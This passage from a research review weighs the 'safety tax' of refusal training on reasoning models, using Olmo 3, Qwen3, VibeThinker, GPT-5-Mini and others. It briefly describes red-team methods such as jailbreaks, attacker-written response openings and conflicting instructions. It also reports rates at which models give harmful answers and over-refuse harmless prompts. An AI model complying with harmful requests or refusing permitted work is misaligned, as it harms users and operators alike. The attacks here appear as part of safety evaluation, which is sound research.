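| After 750 steps of RL | 76.8 | 72.5 | 83.5 | 58.1 | 68.8 |
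| After 2,300 steps of RL | 80.6 | 78.1 | 83.3 | 56.7 | 83.6 |

These scores vary less than most in the laboratory studies. Each AIME score averages 32 attempts per problem, and Ettinger and colleagues measured a typical standard deviation between runs of about 0.5 points on AIME 2024, compared with 1.5 on GPQA. The late fall on GPQA is therefore within the normal variation between runs.

The jump in safety during the longer RL run is surprising, since none of the RL data was labelled as safety. Some safety prompts may have entered through the chat data, which drew partly on the same older collection that supplied the SFT safety prompts. The model became much safer while its maths improved, but since no stage trained on safety alone, the table can't show whether maths would have improved more without the safety examples.

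### Olmo 3 and Qwen3 in an outside audit

Latif and colleagues tested the 7B versions of Olmo 3 on two sets of harmful prompts, SORRY-Bench and AILuminate. The table combines their rates of unsafe answers with the scores Ettinger and colleagues published for the same Think models. Olmo 3 Instruct answers without a reasoning trace.

| Version | Unsafe, SORRY-Bench | Unsafe, AILuminate | Developer's safety score | AIME 2025 |
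|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.0 | 35.4 | – | – |
| Think, after SFT | 8.9 | 13.8 | 65.8 | 57.6 |
| Think, after DPO | 12.2 | 18.2 | 67.7 | 62.7 |
| Think, after RL | 7.6 | 15.3 | 70.7 | 64.6 |
| Instruct, after SFT | 3.0 | 4.8 | – | – |
| Instruct, after DPO | 5.3 | 8.9 | – | – |
| Instruct, after RL | 3.9 | 9.8 | – | – |

After DPO, the developer's safety score improved by about two points, but the audit found more unsafe answers on both sets of prompts. Whether a change in reasoning at this stage came with better or worse safety therefore depends on which test is used.

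The Instruct models gave fewer unsafe answers than the Think models at every stage. Latif and colleagues treat the two as branches from one base model and warn that differences in data and objectives prevent a clean comparison. But *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026), a study of how language models make risky choices, notes that the 7B Instruct model began its SFT from the Think model's SFT checkpoint. The fall in unsafe answers from 8.9% to 3.0% on SORRY-Bench therefore came from further training of a reasoning model. This fall can't be used to calculate a safety tax, because training a model to skip the reasoning trace would by itself make it worse at hard maths.

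The audit also covered models trained with RL directly from the base model. After RL on maths, the rate of unsafe answers was slightly lower than the base model's on SORRY-Bench, at 35.1%, and slightly higher on AILuminate, at 39.2%. After RL on code, the rate was lower on both benchmarks. Reasoning training seems to weaken safety mainly in models that have already learned to refuse, since base models refuse few requests to begin with.

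Qwen3's thinking switch gives a cleaner comparison because the weights stay the same. The models gave more unsafe answers with thinking on, though the smallest increase, 1.7 points for the 8B model, could be chance. The increases were larger, between 5.2 and 13.4 points, when Latif and colleagues also counted harmful text in the trace. A user can therefore get a somewhat safer model by turning thinking off. This trades reasoning for safety, but the comparison doesn't measure the effect of safety training on Qwen3's reasoning, because both modes had the same training.

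#### A repair for VibeThinker-3B

Latif and colleagues also tried to make a released model safer. They chose VibeThinker-3B, a small reasoning model from the Chinese company Weibo, and developed a method called ESPG, which needs no gradients. In each round, it makes 30 copies of the model with random noise in their weights, scores each copy's responses, and moves the model towards the copies that did well. The reward favours refusing harmful requests and helping with harmless ones. A second term pulls the weights back towards their starting point $\theta_0$:

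$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t + \alpha \hat g_t - \alpha\lambda(\theta_t - \theta_0).$$

Here $\hat g_t$ is the direction estimated from the copies, $\alpha$ is the learning rate and $\lambda$ is the strength of the pull. With the settings used, $\alpha = 0.0005$ and $\lambda = 10$, each round cancels 0.5% of the distance the model has moved so far. During training, but not testing, the model also gets a system prompt telling it to refuse harmful requests.

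| Training | Prompts | Unsafe responses | Accuracy on 200 maths problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 15.4% | 93.0% |
| ESPG | 30 | 9.9% | 92.5% |
| Same method without the pull | 30 | 13.8% | 91.5% |
| GRPO | 1,000 | 15.2% | 88.0% |

After ESPG training, the model solved one fewer maths problem out of 200, which is no measurable loss, but ESPG removed only about a third of the unsafe responses. After GRPO training, the model solved ten fewer problems and was almost no safer. The drop of ten is about 1.7 standard errors, so it could be due to chance. Each method had a single training run, and GRPO used different prompts and a different amount of compute, so we can't conclude from the table that ESPG is the better method. The results do fit the earlier evidence that keeping the weights close to their starting point protects reasoning.

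### Rankings of released models

*What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (Li, Zhen and colleagues, 2026) tested 32 open models on five sets of harmful prompts, and the three safest were all reasoning models: GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B from OpenAI, and Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B-Thinking from Alibaba. The ranking used each model's worst result under several kinds of attack, averaged over the five sets. If safety training badly damaged reasoning, one might instead expect the safest models to be poor reasoners.

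Li, Zhen and colleagues conclude that reasoning and self-reflection give a significant advantage in safety. Their ranking only partly supports this. Gemma-3-27B, which isn't a reasoning model, was among the top five. Three newer models that can reason, from the Seed-OSS, openPangu and GLM families, ranked below Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a chat model more than a year older.

Comparing the same model with thinking on and off also complicates the conclusion. With no attack on the reasoning trace, four models gave unsafe responses to an average of 16.3% of SORRY-Bench prompts with thinking on and 9.3% with it off. Most of the difference came from harmful text in the trace. In final answers alone, the rate with thinking on was 10.8%. Thinking helped more when an attacker wrote the opening of the model's response, because the model could reconsider as it went on.

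Even a perfect ranking couldn't measure the safety tax. A model's reasoning score is the score it would have had without safety training, minus the tax, and comparing models doesn't separate the two. Suppose thorough safety training lowers one developer's model from 90% to 86%, while light safety training lowers another's from 70% to 69%. The safer model scores 17 points higher, even though safety training lowered its score by four times as many points.

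Developers with more money and skill can improve both reasoning and safety, so the two will tend to rise together however much safety training harms reasoning. Li, Zhen and colleagues warn that safety data, training methods and effort are not comparable across developers. The same problem affects the wider audit by Latif and colleagues, in which GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 5 gave unsafe answers to between 2.5% and 5.5% of prompts, compared with more than half for two 1.5B reasoning models. These results show that one model can reason well and refuse reliably, but not how much better it might have reasoned without safety training.

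### Deliberative alignment and later disclosures

OpenAI described one of the first industrial methods for making reasoning models safe in December 2024. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) sets out four steps:

1. OpenAI trains a reasoning model to be helpful, without any safety data.
2. It gives a reasoning model safety prompts together with the relevant written policy, and collects responses whose traces refer to that policy. A judge model filters them, and OpenAI removes the policy text from the prompts.
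3. It fine-tunes the model on these examples, so that the model learns to recall the policy without seeing it.
4. It continues with RL, using a reward model that can read the policies.

The second step resembles the later ThinkSafe method. If the examples come from a model similar to the one in training, their wording should be close to what the model in training already produces, which may limit the distribution shift.

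Comparing the maths and coding scores of the model produced by the first step with those of the finished model would measure the safety tax for a leading system. OpenAI's announcement doesn't include the earlier model's scores. It compares the safety of o1 with that of GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and reports that o1 was better both at resisting jailbreaks and at answering harmless prompts from XSTest. Because these are different models, the results don't isolate the effect of deliberative alignment on safety either.

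A later OpenAI paper does give before-and-after figures, for a narrower kind of safety training. In *IH-Challenge*, Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026) used RL to teach GPT-5-Mini which instructions take priority when they conflict. For example, a rule from a service's operator should override a user's request to break it. An attacker model wrote the conflicting instructions during training, and short programs checked whether GPT-5-Mini had followed the right ones. Some tasks looked forbidden but were allowed, and GPT-5-Mini lost reward if it refused them.

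The model's rate of unsafe behaviour fell from 6.6% to 0.7% with a safety policy in its instructions. Its GPQA Diamond score stayed at 83%, and its AIME 2024 score rose from 93% to 94%. Guo and colleagues mixed in a few tasks to protect general ability, but they name only tool use and writing as examples, so extra maths practice probably doesn't explain the steady scores.

The training did lower the model's scores in chat. Its win rate against o1 fell from 71% to 66%, and a score for how well its style suited users fell from 0.46 to 0.40. Both changes are larger than those in maths and science, and anyone looking for the safety tax with reasoning tests alone would have missed them.

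This is the closest published result to a before-and-after test on a frontier developer's model, but it measures only the effect of the last round of safety training. GPT-5-Mini had already been through OpenAI's ordinary safety training, and any reasoning ability it lost then would have lowered the "before" score too.

### From small models to frontier models

Nearly all the laboratory experiments used models with 32 billion parameters or fewer, and the one test on the full 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 included no maths or coding. But size may matter less than which model the safety training starts from. Many of the experiments used distilled DeepSeek models, a family that Li, Zhen and colleagues found to be among the three most vulnerable of the 13 they tested.

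A less safe model needs a larger change to become safe. *ThinkSafe* gives the smallest such change as $-\log \alpha$, where $\alpha$ is the model's chance of answering a prompt safely. This is roughly 0.9 for s1.1, which answered about 40% of harmful prompts safely, and about 0.07 for GPT-5-Mini, which behaved safely 93.4% of the time before its extra training. The two safety rates come from different tests, and the calculation treats each average as if it applied to every prompt, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that a mostly safe model needs much less change.

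Developers also choose among many training runs. The Olmo 3 team tried several learning rates for the SFT stage, compared the resulting checkpoints on its full set of tests, and merged two of them. A developer using this process would discard a run that lost 31 points in maths. Released models therefore show how much loss remains after a developer has avoided the worst settings, rather than how much damage safety training can do.

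The 31-point loss is most relevant to people who download an open reasoning model and train it to refuse requests. Much like the researchers who found the loss, they often have a small dataset, no reasoning examples to mix in and little computing power to try other settings. The result gives frontier developers a reason to test for the same failure, but it is a poor guide to how large a loss they should expect.

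Percentages don't transfer easily even between models from one laboratory. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) reports that when the Allen Institute reused its Olmo 3 post-training data on a model with a different architecture, the new model did better than Olmo 3 on tests of knowledge but worse on long reasoning tests such as AIME. The team had not yet studied how the new architecture affected safety.

Frontier models also need harder tests, since GPT-5-Mini already solved 93% of AIME 2024 before its extra training. OpenAI and DeepSeek are well placed to run more informative ones. OpenAI could test the helpful-only model from before deliberative alignment, and DeepSeek could test R1 at step 1,300, both on problems that the finished models still often get wrong.
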